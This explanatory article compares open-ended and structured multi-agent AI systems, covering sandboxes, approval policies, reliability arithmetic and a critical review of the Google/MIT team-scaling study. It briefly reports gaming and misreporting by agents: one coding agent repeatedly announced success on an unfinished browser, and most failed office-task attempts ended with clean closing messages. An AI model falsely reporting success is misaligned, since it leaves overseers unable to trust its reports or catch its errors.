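# Open-ended and structured multi-agent AI systems: control, value and reliability

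## What makes an AI system open-ended or structured

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it stops. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and manage people's mail. They build them in two broad styles. An open-ended agent chooses its own steps and tools while its user directs it in conversation. In a structured system, the designers fix in advance how the task is divided, the order of the steps, which actions need approval, or which data and tools each part can access.

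It is hard to say whether open-ended or structured systems work better, because "structured" covers several largely unrelated decisions. A company adds structure when it replaces one agent with a team of twelve, but also when it keeps its one agent and removes its ability to delete files. There is no reason to expect these two changes to lead to the same gains or the same accidents.

### The agent loop

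*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness, a layer of ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message for the user. The user's next message starts the loop again with the earlier history attached.

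The model only produces text, and the harness carries out every action that affects a file or a bank account. A limit that must hold whatever the model writes therefore has to be enforced in the harness or in a layer below it. A prompt asking the model to be careful is a weaker safeguard, because the model can still write something that breaks the limit.

The prompt also grows with every round, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. An agent that has worked for hours is therefore working partly from a condensed account of its earlier work.

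When a customer wants a refund, an agent might look up the order, read the refund policy, check the delivery date, issue the payment and write to the customer. That takes five rounds of the loop, and nobody told the agent to follow that order.

### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents in a way that much of the industry now uses. In a workflow, program code sets the path and calls the model at fixed points along it, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. A refund workflow might use one model call to sort incoming messages into refund requests, technical problems and general questions, with separate instructions and tools for each category. Another common workflow chains several model calls, with a programmed check between them.

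Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. They warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. They mostly advise building the simplest system that works. Their advice draws on Anthropic's work with customers rather than a controlled test, and Anthropic sells the models that run both kinds of system.

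The distinction is good, but one of Anthropic's own examples doesn't fit it neatly. Schluntz and Zhang list as a workflow the pattern in which a central model, the orchestrator, breaks a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. They also say that the orchestrator decides what the parts are. Code fixes only the general steps of dividing the work and combining the results. The model makes the plan, so the system is an agent by the definition a few paragraphs earlier.

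Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* offers a clearer test for such cases, based on who controls the next action while the system is running. A "team" of models with job titles is a script if it follows a fixed procedure, even one with many branches and votes. If the model can change the plan partway through, the system is agentic, even if the plan began as a flowchart. Many products combine the two, for instance by scripting simple refunds and passing the rest to an agent.

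Even this test covers only one decision. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation lists several separate ones, including which subtask comes next, whether to bring in another agent, and when to ask a human. The developer can make any of these decisions in advance or leave it to the model.

### Four separate choices

Four choices matter most when comparing real systems: who controls the plan, how many agents there are, which steps require approval, and what each agent is allowed to access or change.

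The plan can be in program code, in a model, or in the mind of a user who gives directions one message at a time.

The number of agents depends on how the work is divided. An orchestrator can start subagents, each with its own context window, so a subagent can read forty documents without filling the orchestrator's window. The orchestrator then receives only what the subagent reports back. Passing work between agents also takes extra computation, called coordination overhead. A team of agents can also magnify one member's mistake, an effect that researchers at Google and MIT have measured.

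An approval step makes an action wait until a person, a program or another model allows it, though people may not read carefully what they approve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. At its approver level, an agent asks the user only when it gets stuck or reaches something risky, while an observer has an activity log and an emergency off switch.

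Access is the choice people most often confuse with approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex manual, calls the two "different controls that work together". The sandbox is a permission boundary, which means that software outside the model limits what data the agent can reach and what actions it can take. Its three common settings let the agent only read files, also edit files inside its working folder, or work without restrictions. The approval policy also has three common settings: the agent asks before running any command that is not on a trusted list, asks before leaving the sandbox, or never asks.

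According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the "never ask" approval policy works with every sandbox setting, so whether an agent asks for approval is independent of what the sandbox lets it do. An agent that never asks is sensible to run unattended overnight if it can only read files, but it can wipe the disk if it has no sandbox.

Codex users can also have a second model handle approvals. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the boundary on what the agent may touch stays the same. That boundary doesn't cover every tool, however. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex itself provides, but tools that users connect from outside have to supply their own protection, so an agent's access has to be checked tool by tool.

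Here are three typical systems, with settings chosen for illustration.

| System | Who holds the plan | Number of agents | Where approval is required | What each agent may touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent steered by chat | The model, which revises it with each message from the user | One | Before any email goes out | One mailbox and one calendar |
| Orchestrator with subagents | The orchestrator, a model | Twenty-one | Nowhere | A whole computer with open internet access |
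| Fixed refund pipeline | Program code | None; a single model call sorts the request | A person approves refunds above $100 | One order record and one refund function |

The orchestrator's team has by far the loosest approvals and access of the three systems, although its number of agents makes it look the most organised. The personal agent improvises every step but can do relatively little damage. If it had the user's bank login and no longer needed approval, and the twenty subagents were limited to read-only search, the personal agent would become the riskier system, even with the same plans and number of agents in each. So when a product with many agents does well or causes serious harm, the number of agents may not be the reason.

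### Value, risk exposure and reliability

Value delivered is the worth of the useful work completed, minus the cost of computing and staff time. If a system attempts 100 tasks worth $10 each, completes 90, and uses $100 of computing and $200 of staff time, it delivers $600, or $6 per task attempted.

Risk exposure is the likelihood of a harmful action multiplied by the damage that the agent's access allows. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and can lose $10,000 each time, its exposure is $10 per task. Capping the loss at $100 reduces the exposure to 10 cents per task, even if the model makes just as many mistakes.

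Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. When they ran 15 models on simulated customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks. The simplest model treats a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 50 steps of a 50-step task succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. This gain from an imperfect check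 is a strong argument for structure.

This depends on the check repairing the errors it finds. A check that only detects an error and halts leaves the success rate at 61%, though it does turn many silent failures into visible ones. The check also has to examine the right evidence. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and several universities, gave models 507 office tasks such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims, then compared the company records with what they should have been. Across 12 models, 85% of the failed attempts ended with a clean closing message and no sign of trouble, so a check that read only that message would have missed all of them.

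The other weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human-equivalent work, so that each agent has a half-life. Some evidence suggests that agents do worse than this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. It estimates that 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled this pattern, based on a hand review that involved some judgement.

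Other evidence points the opposite way. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a study for Postman, which makes tools for software requests, tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked requests. On the 20-part chains, the models' success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the separate parts. Some of that gap may come from the benchmark's design. The parts only occasionally depend on each other, and the typical successful run needed just 14 calls, so a 20-part chain often took less work than 20 separate tasks.

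Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate and now thinks the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data cannot settle this. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are much harder than others, the hard ones fail early, the easy ones survive, and the combined curve looks just like that of an agent whose failure rate falls. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models followed either a short list of steps or one twice as long. Accuracy on the shared first steps was lower in the long version every time. The task was artificial, but if the result holds for ordinary work, splitting a job into short pieces would help even without added checks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems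 about right. The 61% and 90% figures show why checks matter, but they are poor forecasts.

Reliability depends both on the steps within one task and on whether the system would succeed at the same task again. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced a measure of this repeatability called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on every run, has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Repeatability can't be measured from a single test run, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published success rates too often rest on one.

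But if the 90% comes from nine tasks in ten always working and the tenth never working, the rate of success on all eight runs is 90%, not 43%. Real agents fall between these two figures, and where they fall differs a good deal from model to model. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 succeeded on nearly the same share of attempts, 66.5% and 65.4%. Over 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on 241 tasks and GPT-5.4 on only 128. Claude Opus 5 also failed every time on more tasks, 106 against 45 for GPT-5.4.

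These two models need different structures. If failures are concentrated on particular tasks, the designer can identify those tasks and send them to a person, but if failures are scattered, any run might fail and every run needs checking. How much this matters depends on whether a person sees the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but still be unfit to work alone.

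### A refund desk, with invented numbers

The yardsticks pull against each other, and a worked example shows how. All of its figures are invented. A shop handles refund requests, and each one that it resolves correctly is worth $8 to it in staff time saved. For each design:

Net value per task = success rate × benefit − running cost − review cost − harm rate × loss per harmful action

In the open-ended design, one agent handles the whole request, including paying the refund. In the gated design, the agent prepares the refund, another model call summarises the case, and an employee must approve the refund before it is paid. The approval step lowers the success rate slightly, because employees sometimes reject valid refunds.

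| | Success rate | Running cost | Review cost | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 95% | $0.40 | none | 0.5% |
| Gated | 92% | $0.60 | $1.00 | 0.05% |

Before counting losses from harm, the open-ended design earns 0.95 × $8 − $0.40 = $7.20 per task, and the gated one earns 0.92 × $8 − $1.60 = $5.76. The gate costs $1.44 per task, including $1 for the employee's time, and lowers the rate of harmful actions by 0.45 percentage points. The designs break even when 0.0045 × loss = $1.44, or at a loss of $320 per harmful action.

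| Loss per harmful action | Open-ended, net per task | Gated, net per task |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $6.70 | $5.71 |
| $320 | $5.60 | $5.60 |
| $2,000 | −$2.80 | $4.76 |

The gate is a waste of money for a shop that sells T-shirts, but a jewellery shop's profitable system could start losing money without it.

The $320 break-even loss depends heavily on the assumptions, especially that the employee stops nine in ten harmful actions. If tired reviewers stop only half, the break-even loss rises to $576, and if they stop none, the gate is never worth its cost, however large the loss. Cheaper review lowers the break-even loss. At 25 cents per case, perhaps with a model approving the actions, it falls to about $153, provided that the model catches as much as the person did.

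The designer can also partly control the loss per harmful action. Say the jewellery shop keeps the open-ended agent, removes the employee, and has the payment software block any refund above $200. Success falls to 94% because a few legitimate refunds exceed that limit. The harm rate stays at 0.5%, but no harmful refund can cost more than $200, so the net value is at least $6.12 per task, better than either design in the bottom row of the table. This works only if bad refunds are the only danger, because a cap on payments doesn't stop an agent from emailing one customer's address to another.

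"Loss" here means an average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the severity of agents' failures is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. Suppose that 199 of every 200 harmful actions cost the shop $20 each and the other costs $100,000. The average loss is about $520, so the shop should pay for the gate. But a shop that has run the open-ended agent on 20,000 refunds has seen only about 100 harmful actions. There is a 61% chance that none of them was the expensive kind, in which case the shop's records would show an average loss of only $20.

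## A controlled comparison of five designs by Google and MIT

Many claims that teams of agents beat single agents come from comparisons in which the team also had different prompts, different tools or more computing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT ran a single agent and four kinds of team on the same tasks with the same tools and prompts, and tried to match their computing budgets. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one of the five designs and one of six benchmarks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

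Using a team instead of one agent changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all benchmarks and team designs, but the change on individual benchmarks ranged from a 70% loss to an 81% gain. The study is most useful for what it suggests about why the results varied so much.

### Who talks to whom

The single agent works in one loop of up to ten rounds. An independent team has three agents that never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out work to three subagents, reads their results and can give them more work, for up to five rounds. A decentralized team has no leader, and its members debate over three rounds until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its subagents can also message each other.

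| Design | Who exchanges messages | Average turns | Coordination overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody, until a final step joins the outputs | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | The orchestrator with each subagent | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each subagent, and some subagents with each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

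Overhead is the percentage of extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A centralized team takes 27.7 turns and a single agent takes 7.2, so the team's overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 285%. The hybrid team takes six times as many turns as the single agent and succeeds slightly less often.

The five designs differ in the number of agents and in who holds the plan, which are two of the four choices that make a system structured. Access is the same in all five, and none includes an approval step.

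### Large gains in finance, large losses in crafting

The six benchmarks cover different kinds of work. Finance Agent consists of questions that would take a financial analyst 15 to 30 minutes to answer. In PlanCraft, an agent makes objects in the video game Minecraft from the materials it holds. Workbench gives agents 16 tools for office tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. BrowseComp-Plus requires agents to combine facts from many web pages. In SWE-bench Verified, they fix reported bugs in real software, and in Terminal-Bench, they do technical jobs by typing commands.

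| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |
| Workbench | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
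| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |

The changes in brackets are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is a rise of 28 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes with an example of each. In PlanCraft, a single agent needs three turns to craft a wall from diorite, a kind of stone. It looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into a two-by-three grid, and crafts the wall. A centralized team divides the same job between an agent that researches the recipe, one that checks the inventory and one that does the crafting. The recipe lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent has anything useful to do, and the rest of the effort goes into messages.

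In the finance example, a single agent searches the web for news of a merger, makes a shallow search of company filings, and then spends turns three to seven following one lead after another, so its research is too narrow. In the centralized team, one agent researches regulation and news, another researches filings with the US securities regulator, and a third researches the effect on the company's operations. None of them has to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combines their findings.

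The examples help explain the results, but the finance example overstates the orchestrator's contribution. Independent teams, which have no orchestrator and no communication, also scored about 55%, a relative improvement of 57% over the single agent. Having three agents do the searching therefore accounts for roughly 20 of the 28 percentage points gained, and supervision and teamwork account for at most the remaining eight or so.

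The loss in the crafting example also depends on Kim and colleagues' rule that every centralized team had three subagents, whether or not the task had three parts. An orchestrator allowed to do a small job itself might have avoided much of that loss.

The researchers also tried to capture the difference between tasks in a single complexity score, and proposed that teams help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. But the score barely separates the best task for teams, Finance Agent (0.407), from the worst, PlanCraft (0.419). It is also circular as a predictor, because one of its three components is how badly teams did on the benchmark. Whether the parts of a task can be worked on separately is a better guide, as Kim and colleagues also conclude, but they have no independent measure of it.

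A smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus mixed strong and weak models from the same company in centralized teams. For all three companies, strong subagents with a weak orchestrator outperformed weak subagents with a strong one. The gaps were only 2 to 5 percentage points and could be due to chance, but they raise doubts about the common practice of reserving the best model for the orchestrator.

### A 17-fold error that is not a failure rate

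In the study's most quoted figures, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. Despite the first figure, independent teams do not fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

The study measures error amplification in two ways. The task-level measure is the share of tasks the team fails divided by the share the single agent fails.

For centralized teams on Finance Agent: (1 − 0.631) / (1 − 0.349) = 0.369 / 0.651 = 0.57

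For independent teams on PlanCraft: (1 − 0.170) / (1 − 0.568) = 0.830 / 0.432 = 1.92

The finance team therefore fails 43% less often than the single agent. The PlanCraft result is the worst for any team design on any of the benchmarks, and even there the failure rate doesn't quite double. It could rise at most 2.3-fold (1 / 0.432) on PlanCraft, because the single agent already fails 43.2% of the tasks. A 17.2-fold rise is possible only where a single agent fails fewer than 6% of tasks, and single agents failed 37% even on Workbench, the study's easiest benchmark for them.

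Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3 overall. The ratio calculated from the average success rates in the first table is 1.18 for independent teams and within 3% of 1 for the other three designs.

The 17.2 and 4.4 come from the other measure, which the researchers estimated from the text agents produced while working. They define it as the extra work that arises when coordination between agents breaks down. It is hard to see how that definition produces these numbers, because the highest figure belongs to independent teams, the one design whose agents never coordinate. These teams have a coordination failure rate of 0% in the study's own classification of errors. The researchers also used a single figure for each design across all six benchmarks. When they tested whether the measure helped to predict success, after allowing for the other factors, they found no detectable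 effect (p = 0.66).

The classification of errors, which builds on a catalogue of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, is better evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Centralized teams lost track of something already established, such as a figure found earlier, at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

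In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) treats a team much like a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each of *n* agents handles one part of a job and independently gets it wrong with probability *p*, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is at most *np*, or *n* times one agent's failure rate. If a central reviewer removes a share *d* of the errors, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*) times that rate.

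In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software change and each has a 10% chance of error. The whole change fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as a single agent would. With a reviewer that catches half the errors, it fails 14.3% of the time.

These exact percentages assume that the agents make mistakes independently, but the upper limit does not. If all three agents always made the same mistakes, the team would fail only 10% of the time. However, a reviewer built on the same model may miss the same mistakes, which would make *d* small.

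A bigger problem is that the model's *n*-fold amplification compares three agents doing three parts of a job with one agent doing only one part. A single agent that did all three parts, with the same chance of error on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time. The model therefore gives no reason to think that dividing a job among agents makes it riskier.

With the study's three workers, the limit in Banu's model would be 3, far below 17.2. Banu warns against treating 17.2 and 4.4 as values of the model's terms but still describes them as ratios of failure rates, so even a careful reader can confuse the two measures.

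### Do teams stop helping above 45%?

The study's best-known practical advice is that teams improve results when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks, and worsen them when it succeeds on more. A plausible reason is that a strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The 45% comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. It predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms set the threshold. One gives the effect of adding agents at an average single-agent score, and its value is +0.040. The other, −0.236, describes how that effect changes as the single agent's score rises. The two cancel out when

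0.040 − 0.236 × *z* = 0, so *z* = 0.17

where *z* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%.

The +0.040 term is not distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to +0.155. That uncertainty alone means the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average score to 0.7 above it. If the term is close to zero, the threshold will always fall close to the average score in the data, and the single-agent scores on these six benchmarks average 45.5%. Harder benchmarks could well have produced a threshold of 30%.

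The −0.236 estimate is also less certain than it looks. Its p-value is 0.004 if all 260 results are treated as independent, but results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105. They still call the threshold effect the study's most robust finding, citing a p-value of 0.004 after the same correction. That corrected value belongs to a different term, which shows only that systems of all kinds score higher on tasks that are easy for a single agent.

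The benchmark averages don't follow the rule closely either. Single agents scored 34.4% on Terminal-Bench, well below the threshold, yet three of the four team designs did worse. On Workbench, single agents scored 62.9%, and decentralized teams still did slightly better. Kim and colleagues recommend decentralized teams for tasks like those in Workbench.

They also checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the check compared the single agent with whichever of the four team designs did best, which nobody knows in advance. The average of the four designs beat the single agent in only six of the nine cases below 45%.

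Each score in this check also comes from only 20 tasks, so its margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Suppose that a model really succeeds 45% of the time, whether alone or in a team. A single agent could easily score 35% by chance, which would make a team seem to help, or 55%, which would make a team seem to hurt. The rule would look right in both cases even though teams made no difference. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) proves more generally that comparing gains with the same baseline used to calculate them makes the gains appear to shrink as the baseline rises.

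Chance is unlikely to explain all of the results. GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, fixed 5% of the software faults alone and between 25% and 35% in each of the four team designs. Teams can probably greatly improve a very weak model's performance on some tasks. The evidence that this benefit disappears once a single agent scores 45% is much weaker.

### Choosing a design in advance

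Kim and colleagues also present their equation as a tool for choosing a design. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among results left out of the fitting. They report that it correctly predicts the best design for 87% of left-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice.

The two figures are compatible, because picking the best design requires only the right ranking. But the 87% applies to new combinations of models and designs on benchmarks already used to fit the equation. If teams nearly always win on Finance Agent and lose on PlanCraft, knowing the benchmark helps a lot in picking the best design. The equation has no term for the benchmark's name, but it includes the number of tools, which is different for each of the six benchmarks and so identifies them. Kim and Liu (2026) described the result as 87% of "unseen tasks"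 in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's announcement of an earlier version with 180 configurations. "Unseen tasks" suggests a much broader ability.

The measures of coordination add very little explanatory power. An equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an R² of 0.360, and adding all the other terms, including the coordination measures, raises it by 0.013. Of the four versions the researchers compared, the full equation has the worst (highest) score on the Akaike criterion, a standard measure that penalises extra terms, though they describe it as the best.

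The equation was also tested on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For each model, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, with a score of 56%. The hybrid teams scored 39%, 44% and 40%, and a centralized or decentralized team did best each time. These errors make the equation too unreliable for choosing a design for a new product. Trying one agent and one team on a sample of the actual work would be more informative.

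The same test gives more support to the 45% rule. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while the two Gemini models rose from 36% to 50% and from 34% to 48%. But all three results come from one benchmark, and each team score is again the best of four.

### A test with customers

In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on conversations with customers, a setting the original study left out. They used τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, with tasks from an airline, a shop and a phone company. Another model played the customer. Six models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family each worked alone and as a centralized team, over about 7,950 conversations. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and limited the team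 to four times a single agent's typical output.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task area that passed their technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points in the main analysis. The rule predicts that a team will help when the single agent scores below 45%, but only two combinations were clearly below that level, and the team lost by 13 and 22 points in those. The rule was right about all ten combinations above 45%, but the simpler rule that the single agent always wins was also right about them.

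Much of the loss came from teams using up their allowance before they finished. Without the limit, one of the two low-scoring teams matched its single agent but produced 5.5 times the typical output. The other still scored 10 points below its single agent.

This is good evidence against using that particular team, but weaker evidence against teams in general. The orchestrator did not receive the descriptions of the database tools, so it often requested actions that didn't exist or got their details wrong. The database agent carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's instructions for changes exactly as written. Giving the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this change. The result also depends somewhat on the simulated customer. In the tied combination, using a different model as the customer turned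 the tie into a 10-point gain for the team.

To help separate the effect of using a team from the effect of its procedure, Yang and Shi gave a single agent the team's routine of planning and reviewing each step, with the same limit on output. On the phone company's tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. The routine didn't lower the success rate when one agent carried it out, so the team's lower rate came from dividing the work or from hiding the tools from the agent that made the plan.

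### Equal budgets

A team that uses more computation than a single agent may perform better for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues say that they matched all their systems at about 4,800 reasoning tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces as it thinks) per trial, but their other figures don't fit with this. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded almost equally often, yet the single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which is only possible if the teams used about three times as many tokens. Single agents were also limited to ten rounds, while the three subagents of a centralized team could use up to 45 in total.

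If the teams did have more computing, their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because they lost despite it. Their gain on Finance Agent becomes harder to interpret, because a single agent allowed to keep searching might have achieved some of it.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled the budget more directly, giving single models and five team designs the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several facts in sequence. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, single models averaged 29% and debating teams 37%. At 500 tokens, the single models were level or slightly ahead, at 39% to 38%. Tran and Kiela report that the single model was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget above the smallest. The comparison is less exact for Google's models, which did not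 reliably use the number of thinking tokens requested.

They also give a theoretical reason. Let *C* be everything that a single agent has in its context and *M* the messages that a team makes from it. Since *M* comes entirely from *C*, it can't contain more information about the right answer than *C* does, a result known as the data processing inequality. An ideal reader of *C* therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*. But real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, so a team that filters and organises the material can do better than a single agent.

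The argument assumes that all the information is available at the start. Three agents that search different sources bring in facts that a single agent might never have found, and the inequality doesn't rule out a benefit from those facts. This may be why teams did so well on Finance Agent and so poorly in Tran and Kiela's tests, where the models answered from information they already had.

An even simpler alternative to a team is one model that answers the same question several times and takes a vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies to see how much this matters. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers without debate 74.7%. The vote used the debaters' own opening answers, so the debate took more computation and made the result worse.

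Across the nine studies, 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer also included a result for repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the team did no better than repeated sampling. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below single-model baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. Voting requires answers that can be counted, so it helps less with a written report or a large piece of software.

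Some newer designs do better. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares three ways to use a compute budget: many separate agents, one big team, or several small teams that work in parallel and share ideas on a simple forum. The small teams beat both alternatives, and their lead over separate agents grew with the budget. The evidence comes from only 10 or 11 team runs per task, and someone has to identify the best team's answer, which is difficult without a reliable test.

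*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains with up to 128 agents. Kim and colleagues had estimated that a team of ten would need about 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for one agent, and that beyond three or four agents a fixed budget leaves too little for each. The newer study attributes such limits to agents reading everything the others write. In its system, agents publish findings to a shared store, and citations from other agents help identify the useful ones. No agent has an assigned job, so a broken one does little damage. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4%, and adding an eighth that failed at every step left the score unchanged.

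How agents share work may therefore matter more than how many there are. Cursor, which makes coding software, switched from equal agents to planners and workers in its own large projects. The most useful comparison for a buyer would include cost. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how much a team's score improves, compared with a solo agent's, for each extra $100 the team spends.

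The strongest models in the main part of the Google and MIT study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. If the tendency behind the 45% rule is real, better models will make teams unnecessary for more of today's tasks. But people also give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent's success rate may be low again.

### Approvals and permissions

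Kim and colleagues did not vary approvals or permissions. Every design had the same tools, no action needed approval, and a mistake had no consequence beyond a failed task. Their results are therefore relevant to the value that teams deliver, but hardly at all to risk exposure. A company can't infer from the PlanCraft losses that it should remove a spending limit, or from the finance gains that an orchestrator makes a payment system safe.

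Yang and Shi come closer, because they counted database changes that the correct solution did not include. Single agents and teams each handled 1,950 conversations. Such changes occurred in 55 of the single agents' failures and 43 of the teams', a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The team's policy advisor could advise only when the orchestrator asked, and it could not stop any action. Yang and Shi also designed a version in which the advisor could veto an action beforehand, but they have not tested it.

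## Building large software with many agents: a browser and a compiler

The tasks in the Google and MIT comparison were small enough for one agent to attempt in ten rounds. Large software can take a human team months or years, and it is often unclear at the start how to divide the work. In early 2026, the coding company Cursor used hundreds of agents to write a web browser. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 agents to write a C compiler, which translates programs in the C language into instructions for a processor. Both projects tried letting agents of equal status claim their own tasks, which failed at Cursor but worked for Carlini.

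Cursor and Anthropic sell the tools and models involved, and nearly all the information about how the agents worked comes from them. But both companies published the resulting code, so outsiders could examine it.

SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed its coding tool Grok Build, though the tool still uses its old agent harness, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser, described the project in January 2026 in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and gave more detail three weeks later in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

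Both projects stored their code with Git, a program that keeps a history of saved changes, called commits, and merges changes from several authors. When two authors change the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what the combined version should be.

### From one agent to twenty equals

Lin began by having one agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, write a detailed plan for a browser, and then kept telling it to continue. The agent lost track of what it was doing and often stopped to announce success when the browser was far from finished. Next, Lin had it map the dependencies between parts of the work, and manually started separate agents on the parts that could be done in parallel. This got more work done, but the results were little better because the agents couldn't communicate.

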